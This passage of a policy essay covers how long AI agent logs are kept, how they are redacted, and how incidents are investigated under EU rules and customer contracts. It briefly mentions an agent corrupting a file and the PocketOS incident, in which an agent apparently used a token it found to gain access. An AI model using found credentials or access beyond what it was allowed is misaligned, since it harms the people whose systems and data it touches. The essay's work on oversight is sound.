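Logs may be deleted before anyone investigates an incident. If an agent corrupts a file on 1 March and somebody notices on 15 April, a log kept for 30 days is already gone. When Ezell and colleagues examined retention policies in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no retention at all. The log of an honest mistake is likely to be deleted sooner than the log of deliberate misuse, because such mistakes usually don't violate usage policies.

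Keeping all logs forever would create other dangers. A coding agent's log may contain passwords, customers' personal data and a company's unpublished code, which makes it valuable to thieves. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents can use people's accounts or make financial decisions. Logs should also be kept longer when agents can permanently delete data. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could request the full versions.

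Redaction often removes little that an investigator needs. In the PocketOS incident, an investigator would need to know which token the agent used, where the agent found it and what access it gave, but not the token's characters. Customers' names are usually irrelevant too. System prompts and reasoning text are harder to redact, because the passage a developer wants to protect may be the one that explains the failure.

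In the EU, the AI Office will supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and will receive serious-incident reports from their providers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This would cover an agent that Anthropic builds on Claude, but Cursor's agent running on Claude would normally fall to national authorities. The text on EUR-Lex lets the AI Office inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and require it to retain data, though a retention order can't recover logs the company has already deleted. A company under investigation can see the AI Office's file, subject to the protection of others' business secrets, but the same provision gives no such right to whoever suffered the harm.

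Confidential access to the full records is probably the right compromise, but it makes the investigators hard to check. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest publishing part of the incident data or regular summaries of trends. They also warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse incidents in depth. Customers can act without waiting for regulators. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, recommend that organisations deploying agents require access to incident records and an independent review. Otherwise, they warn, users risk becoming "liability sponges" for failures that others shaped. A company can negotiate these rights most easily before it buys an agent, while the supplier still wants the contract and no loss has occurred.
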